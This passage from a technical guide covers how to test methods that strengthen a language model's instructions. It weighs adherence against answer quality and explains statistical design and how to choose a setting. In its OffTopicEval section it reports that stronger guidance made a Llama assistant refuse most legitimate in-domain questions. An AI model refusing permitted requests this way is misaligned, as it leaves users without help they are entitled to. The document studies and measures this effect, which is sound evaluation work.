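How much SpotLight reduces quality also depends on the task. Venkateswaran and Contractor raised the target on IFEval and on a test where the system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. IFEval scores stayed fairly stable. On the refusal test, the model refused more of the harmful requests but also answered fewer of the harmless ones.

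They also report that SpotLight improved answers to multi-hop questions, but in that test they increased attention to the supporting facts in the prompt instead of an instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that emphasizing an instruction leaves quality unharmed, only that pointing a model to the evidence helps it answer.

### Why too much weight can hide the question

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the loss of relevance with a simplified model of reasoning, in which the prompt supplies rules and each rule can add a fact to working memory. A rule's effect depends on its share of attention, and if the share is too small, the fact isn't added.

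Suppose that one rule comes from the instruction and nine come from the user's question and recipe, and that each starts with 10% of the attention. Suppose also that a rule needs at least 5% to have an effect. If the software multiplies the instruction's weight by M, each of the other nine rules gets 1 ÷ (M + 9):

| Multiplier (M) | Instruction's share | Share of each other rule | Do the other rules have an effect? |
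|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3% | Yes |
| 11 | 55% | 5% | Only just |
| 19 | 68% | 3.6% | No |

The theory therefore predicts that moderate weighting is safe but heavy weighting suppresses information the answer needs. At M = 19 in this example, the assistant would use ounces but ignore the recipe. A real model has no single cut-off, so its answers would probably get worse gradually. Nobody can count the rules in a real prompt, so a developer can't use the theory to work out which M is too high.

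The researchers checked the theory on a small model trained to solve logic puzzles. Raising the multiplier M from 1 to about 12 lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This supports the claim that moderate weighting is safe, but they did not raise M high enough to test the predicted collapse.

Guardieiro and colleagues also use the theory to explain why SpotLight did worse than InstABoost, arguing that a high target leaves too little attention for the rest of the prompt. But when SpotLight raises the instruction's share of a head's attention, it can't raise it above the target, so a target of 0.4 leaves at least 60% for other tokens. InstABoost at M = 19 leaves only 32% in a head where the instruction started at 10%, yet its sample answer stayed relevant.

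A better explanation may be that SpotLight changes the wrong heads. Some heads normally give the instruction almost no weight, presumably because they do other work, such as keeping track of the question. With a target of 0.4, SpotLight makes all of them give the instruction at least 29% of their attention, whereas InstABoost barely changes them. This would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that steering every head is worse than steering none. Applying SpotLight only in heads where the instruction already has, say, a 5% share would test this directly, by showing whether relevance recovers.

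### Matching methods on quality or on adherence

A guidance scale of 2, a SpotLight target of 0.2 and two copies of an instruction have no common unit, so the methods can't be compared at equal strength. But each setting produces an adherence score and a quality score, so a tester can compare adherence at equal quality, or quality at equal adherence.

Here are invented results for the cooking assistant, with repetition as one method and InstABoost as the other:

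| Setting | Answers that give ounces (%) | Answers with correct weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 84 | 90 |
| Three copies | 86 | 88 |
| Five copies | 90 | 82 |
| M = 3 | 82 | 90 |
| M = 6 | 90 | 88 |
| M = 12 | 95 | 79 |

Three copies of the instruction and InstABoost with M = 6 both give correct weights 88% of the time, but InstABoost's adherence is four points higher. Five copies and M = 6 both use ounces 90% of the time, but InstABoost's accuracy is six points higher. At 90% accuracy, however, repetition's adherence is two points higher. The curves cross, so a comparison at a single level could favour either method.

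Real sweeps rarely produce exact matches. If one method has settings at 90% and 84% accuracy and the tester wants 88%, running another setting in between is safer than drawing a straight line between the two points, because adherence can change abruptly.

Kang and Kim happened to get a close match on adherence. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, gave Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic problems with a required answer format and scored the format and the answer separately:

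| Method | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, 0.01 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, 0.1 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

In five of the seven rows, the output has the right format about 99% of the time, but accuracy ranges from 38.0% to 87.1%. Someone who looked only at the format scores would think these methods were equally good.

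DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's own method, strengthens the instruction by scaling stored numbers that help determine each token's attention weight. Before using the resulting top token, it checks that the ordinary model gave that token at least half the probability of its top token. If not, DIRECTER tries again with the scaling applied to half as many layers, and eventually falls back on ordinary decoding. The check resembles the plausibility threshold in guidance. Adding a similar check to PASTA and SpotLight reduced the damage from their stronger settings too.

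The prompt with worked examples did as well as DIRECTER here, without any changes to the model's computation. But it did worse than the ordinary prompt on two of the three parts of a long-document test, so it isn't always a good substitute for DIRECTER.

The two SpotLight rows show how much a comparison depends on the chosen setting. Lowering the target from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the format score by 3.4 points and raised accuracy by 40.7. Kang and Kim call 0.3 the official setting and 0.1 the tuned one, but Venkateswaran and Contractor's paper uses 0.1 for all its main tests. Two settings are too few to draw a curve. Other settings might also do better on arithmetic, since Kang and Kim tuned both methods on IFEval.

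Matching also equalizes only the quality measure the tester matched on. Two methods with equal fluency can differ greatly in relevance, as DiffMean and SpotLight do at high strengths. If the methods cause different kinds of damage, the tester needs a plot for each kind.

### Why a shared strength axis doesn't help

Guardieiro and colleagues plot all their methods on one strength axis. SpotLight's targets and the activation-steering strengths already lie between 0 and 1, so they rescaled InstABoost's multipliers to that range, with M = 3 at 0.1 and M = 19 at 0.9. The shared axis makes the figure easy to read, but settings at the same position aren't necessarily equally strong.

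At 0.4 on this axis, SpotLight has a target of 0.4 and InstABoost has a multiplier of 9. Which method is stronger depends on the head. In a head where the instruction starts with a 10% share of attention, SpotLight raises it to 31% and InstABoost to 50%. In a head where it starts with 1%, SpotLight raises it to 29% and InstABoost to 8%. DiffMean doesn't set a share of attention, so it has no equivalent figure.

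The slopes in the figure also depend on the ranges that the researchers chose. If they had fitted multipliers from 3 to 200 onto the same axis, InstABoost's relevance might have fallen as steeply as SpotLight's. The gentle slope shows that InstABoost is fairly safe up to M = 19, but not that it is safer than SpotLight at equal strength, because equal strength isn't defined across the two methods.

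A plot of adherence against quality avoids the problem because strength isn't on either axis. Rewriting M = 9 as 0.4 would change a point's label but not its position. The original setting is still the best label, because a developer needs to know that M was 9 to reproduce the result.

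## Designing the sweep: settings, controls and sample size

In many of the sweeps in the earlier sections, the cause of the result is unclear because there were too few test items or because something else changed along with the strength. Better planning can prevent both problems.

Official guidance on testing language models is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. It covers tests of what a model can do but not of how it tends to behave, so its advice fits the quality axis of a sweep better than the adherence axis.

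### The order of steps

1. Choose the measures, and write down the smallest change in each that would affect the decision. For the cooking assistant, this might be a three-point fall in correct weights.
2. Fix everything except the strength, including the exact model version, the company or software that runs it, the temperature, the limit on answer length and the judge's prompt.
3. Collect the test items and divide them into one set for choosing a setting and another for the final measurement.
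4. Run a handful of items at the weakest and strongest settings, and read the answers.
5. Run the first set without the target instruction, at ordinary strength and at a few widely spaced stronger settings, using the same items every time.
6. Add settings where the curve bends.
7. Choose a setting, then run it and ordinary strength on the second set.

Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. McMillan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, which needed a newer version of the Claude Code software that switched on a reasoning feature by default. Opus 4.7 followed the comment rule in 82% of its functions, compared with 68% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55% for Opus 4.6, but the difference could come from the model or from the software.

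A provider can also change a hosted model without renaming it. NAAIMES warns that providers may alter how they run a model, and that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If a tester runs the plain wording on Monday and the emphatic wording on Thursday, and the provider changes something on Wednesday, the result would look like an effect of emphasis. Sending the prompts for all settings in one shuffled order prevents this.

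Stronger instructions can make answers longer. If the length limit then cuts off the last few ingredients, accuracy will seem to fall.

Reading a few answers early can catch scoring errors. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on writing code under 27 prompts, each combining a format, a persona and a degree of urgency. When the models put code inside JSON, they could write line breaks in a form that the scoring program had to convert before running the code. Without the conversion, almost no code passed its tests. A tester who plotted those scores without reading any answers could have wrongly concluded that asking for JSON makes the models much worse at programming.

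Equal spacing usually works poorly for the first settings of a guidance scale. GPT-J's use of the right programming language peaked at γ = 1.25, and Llama 3.1 8B made most of its gain on System-IFEval by 1.2. A tester who started with 1, 3 and 5 would have missed both. Starting with 1, 1.25, 2, 3 and 5 covers the same range with more settings near ordinary strength, where text models often do best. If the share of correct weights then fell from 88% at γ = 2 to 74% at γ = 3, the next setting to try would be 2.5.

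### Controls

The scores at a stronger setting can change for reasons unrelated to the target instruction's influence. Each control tests one of these other explanations:

| Control | False explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No target instruction | The model would have given ounces anyway |
| Ordinary strength, run twice | Scores change this much between identical runs |
| Neutral text of equal length | A longer prompt has this effect whatever it contains |
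| The same strengthening applied to an irrelevant instruction | Capitals or repetition has this effect whichever instruction it strengthens |
| Several paraphrases of the target instruction | The effect belongs to one particular wording |
| Several answers per item, if the temperature is above zero | The result came from a lucky or unlucky set of answers |

Neutral text is a useful control whenever a stronger setting makes the prompt longer, whether through extra copies of the instruction or more emphatic wording. Jadhav and colleagues recorded that their prompts grew longer as they added constraints, and they call this inherent because real prompts with more constraints are longer too. That is reasonable if the question is how well such prompts work, but it leaves open whether the constraints or the length made the results worse. Adding neutral text could have separated the two effects.

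The irrelevant instruction should be in the prompt at every setting but apply to none of the items. An example is "Give oven temperatures in Celsius" when no question involves an oven. The tester leaves the ounces rule in its ordinary wording and strengthens the oven rule instead, with the same capitals or number of copies. If accuracy falls from 90% to 87% whichever rule is strengthened, the emphasis itself causes the drop. If strengthening the oven rule also makes the model give ounces more often, the capitals may be making it follow the whole prompt more closely. This control is weaker for guidance, because an instruction that doesn't affect the answer leaves little difference for γ to multiply.

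Paraphrases matter because one wording can be unusual. Guidance, for example, helped some of Dong and colleagues' five versions of the same constraints far more than others. Running every paraphrase on every item takes many runs. Assigning each item one paraphrase at random and using it at every setting takes fewer.

### How many items

Quality usually determines how many items a sweep needs, because the losses worth detecting are often smaller than the gains in adherence. Suppose accuracy is 90% at ordinary strength and the developer wants to detect a fall to 87%. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, called the test's power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

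If each setting has its own items, the number needed per setting is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.87, n = 7.84 × 0.2031 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 items.

If both settings use the same items, the number depends on how many answers change. Let b be the share of items that go from right to wrong, and c the share that go from wrong to right:

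n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

If the stronger setting loses 4% of items and gains 1%, n = 7.84 × 0.0491 ÷ 0.0009, or about 430 items. A sweep with five settings then needs 2,150 answers instead of 8,850.

With separate items, one setting may get harder questions by chance, and the calculation has to allow for that. With shared items, a question that is too hard at both settings doesn't affect the difference. The saving shrinks as more answers change in both directions, even though accuracy falls by three points in every row of this table:

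| Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 430 |
| 6 | 3 | 780 |
| 9 | 6 | 1,300 |
| 11.7 | 8.7 | 1,770 |

The bottom row covers the case where an item's result at one setting doesn't help predict its result at the other, so using the same items at both settings doesn't reduce the sample size needed.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that sharing items reduced the number needed by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15, across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Two settings of one model probably agree more often than two different models do, so the factor of four in the example is plausible. A tester should still count the changes in a pilot run of perhaps 100 items before relying on that factor.

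Kotawala warns that some power calculators return half the usual number per setting, so a tester who then adjusts the result for shared items ends up with half as many as needed. A tester can check a calculator by entering 90% and 87%, which should give about 1,770 per setting. Kotawala includes G\*Power among the calculators with this problem, but that seems to be wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that G\*Power gave 796 observations per condition to tell 50% from 57%, almost the same number as the formula for separate items gives.

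### Testing the differences

McNemar's test uses only the items whose result changed. Its statistic is the squared difference between the number of items lost and the number gained, divided by the sum of the two. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 17 items lost and 4 gained out of 430, the statistic is 13² ÷ 21, or 8.0.

When few items change, an exact version of the test is safer. It can't give a significant result unless at least six items change, even if they all change in the same direction. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark about what AI agents are authorized to do, uses the exact version on 45 paired scenarios. Six scenarios are 13% of 45, so no smaller difference could be significant.

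Testing more settings raises the chance of a false alarm. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts on the same documents, uses Cochran's Q to test for any difference among the three and McNemar's test for each pair. A simpler precaution is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If four stronger settings are each compared with ordinary strength, the threshold falls to 1.25% per comparison and the required sample rises from 430 items to about 610.

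A stronger setting may reduce accuracy even if the measured change isn't statistically significant. If 11 of 430 items change from right to wrong under the stronger setting and another 11 change from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −2 to +2 points. A developer who can't accept a loss of one point would need more items.

### Repeated answers

At a temperature above zero, a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Testing the ordinary-strength instruction twice shows how often this happens. If 6% of items change in each direction between identical runs, a real three-point drop in accuracy might appear as 9% of items changing from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. The tester would then need about 1,300 items to detect the drop, unless the model answers each item several times.

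Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for items with K answers each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + L₁ ÷ K + L₂ ÷ K) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference to detect, and V is how much the true effect of the stronger setting varies from question to question. L₁ and L₂ are the variation due to luck at the two settings. Repeated answers reduce the effect of luck but not V. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would cut it only to about 6.6, so detecting a smaller difference would take more questions.

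Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in each model's answers usually outweighs the variation between questions, so sampling several answers per question can help a lot. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy typically need to differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also using repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

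The benefit of repeating questions depends on the task. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables, each model was fairly consistent when it repeated a question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical validity, the models were less consistent and the questions varied less in difficulty. Repeating questions should therefore help more on the logic task, while adding new questions should help more on the table task.

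Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a shortcut for removing randomness, unless zero is the temperature under study. A zero temperature changes the model's behaviour and can exaggerate small differences between questions. For example, if the model gets one true-or-false question right 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, at zero it may always get the first right and the second wrong. Answers can still vary at zero, and NAAIMES gives the way a provider groups requests into batches as one cause.

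### Clusters of related items

Suppose the 430 items are ten questions about each of 43 recipes. If the emphatic wording makes the assistant misread one recipe's ingredients, several of that recipe's questions will go wrong together. The tenth question then adds little to what the other nine have shown. To correct for this, multiply the number of items by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of items in each cluster, and r measures how similar the changes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the result is 1.9. The tester therefore needs about 820 questions, since the original 430 carry only as much information as 226 independent ones. New recipes help more than extra questions about the old ones, because at r = 0.1 the questions about one recipe can never carry more information than ten independent questions, however many the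 tester writes.

Correcting for clusters can make a large difference. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error of a model's score, so nine questions carried about as much information as one independent question. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. The effect may be smaller in a sweep, because a hard passage lowers the score at every setting, and most of that cancels out when settings are compared. But it doesn't always cancel. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in a 12,032-question test as clusters, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the test couldn't reliably separate rose from four to six, out of nine.

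Clustering also affects McMillan's result on the position of a rule in a configuration file. The margin of error for the difference between the top and bottom of the file is about six points if every function is independent, but the 529 functions at the top position came from only 50 sessions, so the true margin is probably wider. McMillan's main test avoids this problem with a mixed model, in which each session and each task has its own typical level of compliance. McMillan also ran simulations based on the study's own data to estimate the statistical power of 50 sessions per condition. A tester can do the same with pilot data when a design is too complicated for a formula.

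Instructions, domains and users can all be clusters. If a tester wants to make a claim about style instructions in general, five instructions with 1,000 questions each may be closer to five observations than to 5,000. Fifty instructions with 100 questions each would be much better evidence. With only a few instructions, the tester should draw a separate curve for each and limit the claim to those instructions.

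Whether recipes count as clusters depends on what the developer wants to know. If the app will only ever contain these 43 recipes, they aren't a sample from a larger set, so the developer doesn't need to correct for clustering by recipe. The developer does need that correction if users will bring their own recipes. NIST calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second.

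### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The highest score among several settings is usually partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings would each produce ounces 80% of the time in the long run, and a tester measures each on 200 different items. The highest of the ten scores would average about 84%. Testing every setting on the same items reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the tester needs new items to get a fair score for the chosen setting.

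NAAIMES describes reusing the same items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 1,000 items, the final test would get 200 to 300, too few to detect a three-point loss even if only 5% of answers change. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so a tester could instead set aside 430 items for the final test before running the sweep on the other 570.

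The split should keep clusters whole. If half the questions about a lasagne are in each set, the second set isn't really new. The final run also has to include ordinary strength, because its old score came from different items and can't be fairly compared with the chosen setting's new score. If the tester dislikes the result and picks another setting, the second set has become part of the tuning, and a fair test needs a third set.

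### What to report

To redraw the curve and check it, another researcher needs:

- the full prompt at every setting and its length in tokens, plus the scale convention, baseline prompt and plausibility threshold for guidance
- the model version, provider, software version and dates of the run
- the temperature, reasoning effort and limit on answer length
- every setting the tester tried, including any that the plot leaves out
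- the number of items, clusters and answers per item, and which items the tester used to choose the setting
- the adherence and quality scores at each setting as counts, along with refusals and missing answers
- the number of items lost and gained compared with ordinary strength, with a 95% interval for each difference
- the scoring program, or the judge's version, prompt and agreement with human labels
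- the results of the controls
- a file with one row per answer, giving the item, cluster, setting, paraphrase, text and scores

Missing answers should be counted separately because how often they occur can depend on the setting. In McMillan's study, Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code in 18% of sessions with a configuration file and 40% without one. The compliance rates cover only the sessions that produced code.

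The file of individual answers is the most useful item on the list because readers can't calculate paired changes from averages. Scores of 90% and 87% could mean that the stronger setting lost 4% of items and gained 1%, or lost 12% and gained 9%. Individual results also help readers correct mistakes, such as the duplicated CodeGen scores in Sanchez and colleagues' paper.

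## Finding the frontier and choosing a setting

A finished sweep leaves a list of strength settings, each with a score on every measure. Finding the Pareto frontier takes a few minutes by hand or a few lines of code:

1. Turn every measure so that higher is better. If one measure is the share of questions with a needless web search, use the share without one.
2. Compare each setting with every other, and strike it out if another setting dominates it.
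3. Plot the settings that are left, and label each one with its strength.

The order of the comparisons doesn't matter. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C, so C is still eliminated even if B is eliminated first. Two settings with identical scores don't dominate each other, so both stay, and the cheaper one is the sensible choice.

With only two measures, you can find the frontier quickly by sorting the settings from highest adherence to lowest, putting the higher-quality setting first in a tie. You then go down the list and keep a setting only if its quality is higher than that of every setting above it.

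### Six settings on a test of staying on topic

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot with one job keeps to it. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt sets out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, and a standard reply to requests outside that role.

Each assistant gets three kinds of questions. In-domain questions belong to its job, and it should answer them. ChatGPT-5 wrote these, and three people checked that each one was in-domain. Direct off-topic questions come from MMLU, and the assistant should refuse them. Disguised off-topic questions are the same MMLU questions, which a Llama model has rewritten to look like part of the job. In an invented example, a user tells the appointment assistant that a patient's booking code is the next number after 2, 6, 18 and 54, and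 asks for the code.

The two refusal rates measure adherence. The share of in-domain questions the assistant accepts measures quality, but only weakly, because any answer that isn't a refusal counts as accepted. An assistant could give the wrong opening hours, or write nonsense, and still score 100%.

Dong and colleagues used a smaller version of the test, with 50 in-domain and 50 off-topic questions per assistant, or 1,050 of each. They ran one guidance sweep with a default system prompt as the baseline and another with a negative prompt. The baseline has no effect at γ = 1, so the two sweeps share that setting. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

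| Setting | In-domain questions accepted (%) | Direct off-topic questions refused (%) | Disguised off-topic questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, γ = 1 | 98.89 | 17.93 | 1.37 |
| Default baseline, γ = 2 | 72.54 | 60.63 | 15.37 |
| Default baseline, γ = 3 | 43.89 | 80.71 | 30.35 |
| Negative baseline, γ = 2 | 98.17 | 44.05 | 3.08 |
| Negative baseline, γ = 3 | 97.08 | 55.30 | 3.54 |
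| Negative baseline, γ = 4 | 96.15 | 62.84 | 4.84 |

To find the frontier for the first two measures, we can sort the settings from most to fewest direct refusals. The default baseline at γ = 3 has the most, so it is on the frontier. The negative baseline at γ = 4 is second and has much higher acceptance, so it is also on the frontier. The default baseline at γ = 2 is third, but we can remove it because its acceptance is 72.54%, compared with 96.15% for the negative baseline at γ = 4. The other three settings refuse fewer questions, but they stay on the frontier because each has higher acceptance than every setting above it.

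When the third measure is included, the default baseline at γ = 2 returns to the frontier, because it refused 15.37% of the disguised questions while the setting that had dominated it refused only 4.84%. None of the six settings is now dominated.

Adding measures often puts more settings on the frontier. If six settings had random, unrelated scores, an average of 2.5 would be on the frontier with two measures, 3.7 with three and 5.3 with five. A tester who adds every available measure may therefore be unable to rule out any setting. It is better to include only measures that could change the decision.

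Whether to include the disguised questions on that list depends on the users. Staff using an internal tool have little reason to disguise a question, so a developer could leave that measure out. Some people on a public website will try it, but even the default baseline at γ = 2 answered about 85% of the disguised questions, so a developer who has to stop them needs another method. Lei and colleagues report a 41% improvement for Llama 3.3 70B from a prompt that refers the model back to its system prompt. That method could be added to the same plot as another setting.

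One setting can dominate others even when there are three measures, as happened with Olmo-3.1-32B. With the negative baseline, its scores in the order of the table were 92.00, 52.42 and 12.27 at γ = 2, then 93.80, 53.95 and 12.63 at γ = 3, and 94.35, 54.63 and 12.72 at γ = 4. The strongest setting, γ = 4, dominates the other two because it was best on all three measures. The sweep may therefore have stopped too early, and γ = 5 would be worth trying.

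### Where the paper's text and its tables disagree

In Dong and colleagues' results with the default baseline, in-domain acceptance fell in all five models each time guidance got stronger. Llama went from accepting nearly every legitimate question to refusing more than half. With the negative baseline, acceptance rose in four models and fell by less than three points in Llama. Dong and colleagues write that in-domain acceptance "remains stable or even increases" as guidance gets stronger, which fits only the negative-baseline results. They acknowledge the over-refusal with the default baseline later in the paper.

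The paper also says that the negative prompt's advantage is particularly clear on disguised questions. But with that baseline, refusals of these questions fell in four of the five models and rose only from 1.37% to 4.84% in Llama.

They advise starting between γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, which they call a safe default. On this test, γ = 2 with the default baseline made Llama refuse 27% of legitimate questions, compared with 1% under ordinary decoding. A setting that is safe for a ban on commas can therefore be a bad choice for an instruction about when to refuse.

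### How certain the frontier is

The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, gives a quick check on whether a difference between two settings could be luck. For the difference between two percentages, written as the fractions p₁ and p₂ and each measured on n questions, it is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

Raising γ from 3 to 4 with the negative baseline lowered Llama's acceptance from 97.08% to 96.15%. With 1,050 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.79 points, so the fall is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. Direct refusals, which measure adherence here, rose from 55.30% to 62.84%. That increase is about 3.5 standard errors and almost certainly real.

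These figures are approximate. The percentages in the table don't correspond to whole numbers out of 1,050, so the real counts were probably a little different. The formula also treats the two settings as separate samples and doesn't account for questions being clustered by assistant. Correcting either problem requires the individual answers.

A tester who has the individual answers can use resampling to find out how often each setting stays on the frontier. The tester draws 1,050 in-domain questions at random from the original 1,050, putting each one back after drawing it, so some come up more than once and others not at all. The off-topic questions are resampled the same way. The tester then scores every setting on the same draw, finds the frontier, and repeats the whole process perhaps 2,000 times. If the developer wants to know about assistants that weren't in the test, each draw should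 pick whole assistants instead of single questions.

The published totals allow a rough version for the first two measures, again treating the settings as separate samples:

| Setting | On the measured frontier? | Share of resamples on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, γ = 1 | Yes | 91% |
| Default baseline, γ = 2 | No | 15% |
| Default baseline, γ = 3 | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| Negative baseline, γ = 2 | Yes | 95% |
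| Negative baseline, γ = 3 | Yes | 88% |
| Negative baseline, γ = 4 | Yes | Nearly 100% |

The default baseline at γ = 2 returns to the frontier in 15% of resamples because its refusal rate is only 2.2 points, or about one standard error, below that of the negative baseline at γ = 4. Even in those resamples it would be a poor choice, because it would typically refuse about one more off-topic question in every hundred and turn away 24 more legitimate ones. A tester can avoid being misled by such cases by ignoring any advantage too small to affect the decision.

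Chance can also rule out a good setting. Suppose two settings are equally good and their chance errors on each measure are independent. One will appear to dominate the other about half the time with two measures, and about a quarter of the time with three. Olmo's γ = 3 was worse than γ = 4 by less than a point on every measure, so that result is weak evidence of which is better.

A tester with a limited budget can collect more answers only where they might change the frontier. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025), a paper on optimization in general, gives a rule for this. The tester estimates the probability that a struck-out point really dominates some point on the frontier, and measures the point again unless that probability is very low or very high, when another measurement would be a waste. Under this rule, Olmo's γ = 3 might qualify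 for more questions. Llama's default baseline at γ = 2 wouldn't on the first two measures, because its acceptance is too far behind.

### Why the best-looking setting tends to disappoint

The luck that inflates the highest score in a sweep also makes the measured frontier look slightly better than it is, so the settings on it usually do slightly worse on new questions than they did in the sweep.

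A minimum score adds to the problem. Suppose a developer requires settings to answer at least 96% of in-domain questions. The negative baseline at γ = 4 passes with 96.15%, but the standard error is about 0.6 points, so there is roughly a 40% chance that its true acceptance rate is below 96%. A more cautious developer could apply the minimum to the lower end of the uncertainty range instead. With 95% confidence, that lower limit is about 95.2%, so this setting would pass a minimum of 95% but fail one of 96%.

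The bias is larger when there are few questions and many settings. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On AxBench, a benchmark for making models express a given concept, they had ten prompts per concept and picked the highest-scoring strength for each. They checked their method's other parameters by cross-validation, which means choosing on some prompts and testing on others, but they didn't do this for strength, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. They picked strengths the same way for the rival methods, so the comparison between methods should be less biased than the scores.

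### Setting a quality floor

The frontier usually still contains several settings, so the developer needs a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule is to set a minimum acceptable quality and choose the setting with the highest adherence among those that meet it. The InstABoost study did this with a minimum for fluency.

The choice of setting depends largely on the floor. If the cooking assistant's developer can't tolerate wrong weights in more than 3% of answers, that limit is a good floor because it comes from the product. A floor for a judge's score is harder to justify, since few people know what 85 out of 100 for fluency means to a user.

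Xenos and colleagues used 85 as a floor for both fluency and keeping to the task. They write that nothing makes this number special, and they repeated the whole selection with other floors. The table shows how much three kinds of activation steering strengthened personality traits, as an average percentage increase over the unsteered models:

| Method | Floor of 50 | Floor of 75 | Floor of 85 | Floor of 90 |
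|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering (their own) | 37 | 33 | 29 | 17 |
| Linear-AcT | 26 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| PCA | 28 | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Their own method leads at floors up to 85 but falls behind Linear-AcT at 90. However, at 90, Linear-AcT had no acceptable strength for one of the five traits on one of the three models, so its average leaves that trait out. A strict floor can therefore change which cases a method is scored on. Anyone who reports such an average should also report how many cases had no acceptable setting.

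The highest average any method reached in these tests, taking the lower of its fluency and task scores, was exactly 95, so a floor above that would have excluded everything. A floor below about 70 made almost no difference.

The right floor for a judge's score also depends on the judge. When people and the LLM judge rated the same 296 AxBench answers for fluency from 0 to 2, the people gave 77% of them a 2, while the judge gave 59% a 1. A tester who changes the judge needs a new floor, even if the model and prompts stay the same.

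### Searching for a target level of quality

A tester who knows the required quality can search for the setting that produces it instead of testing evenly spaced settings. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this to compare kinds of activation steering. They started with a range of strengths from 0 to 10, tried the middle, and had a judge score the coherence of the answers. If coherence was above the target, they searched the stronger half of the range, and otherwise the weaker half. Ten rounds narrow the range to less than 0.01, while an evenly spaced sweep that fine would need about 1,000 settings.

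The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. If coherence dips and then recovers, the search can discard the half of the range that contains the best setting. Testing a few widely spaced settings first would reveal a large dip.

Heyman and Vandeputte then interpolated linearly between the two results nearest the target to estimate how strongly the answers showed the trait. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a developer should test the chosen setting before using it.

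The coherence target can change which method scores higher. On Llama 3.2 3B, one method scored 89.6 for the target traits and another scored 79.3 when both had a coherence of 80. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead matched both to the coherence of ordinary prompting, the first fell to 52.6 and the second to 57.4. The judge's instructions also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence, so a coherence target does not rule out wrong answers.

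Suppose a developer wants Llama to accept 90% of in-domain questions on the off-topic test. With the default baseline, linear interpolation between γ = 1 and γ = 2 gives a setting of about γ = 1.34, where Llama would refuse about 32% of direct off-topic questions. With the negative baseline at γ = 4, it refused nearly twice as many and accepted 96% of in-domain questions. The real curve may bend, so the developer would have to test γ = 1.34 to be sure, but the default baseline would need to do far better than this estimate to match the negative baseline.

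### Limiting the damage to ordinary prediction

Quality can be measured without a judge by using cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in existing text. Lower is better, and a program can calculate it on a million tokens. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, propose using it to choose a strength for activation steering in two steps. The first is to find the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, for example because a few tokens take almost all the probability, and rule out everything above it. The second is to choose, from the remaining strengths, the one at which the model most expresses the wanted concept while the added cross-entropy stays within a set limit.

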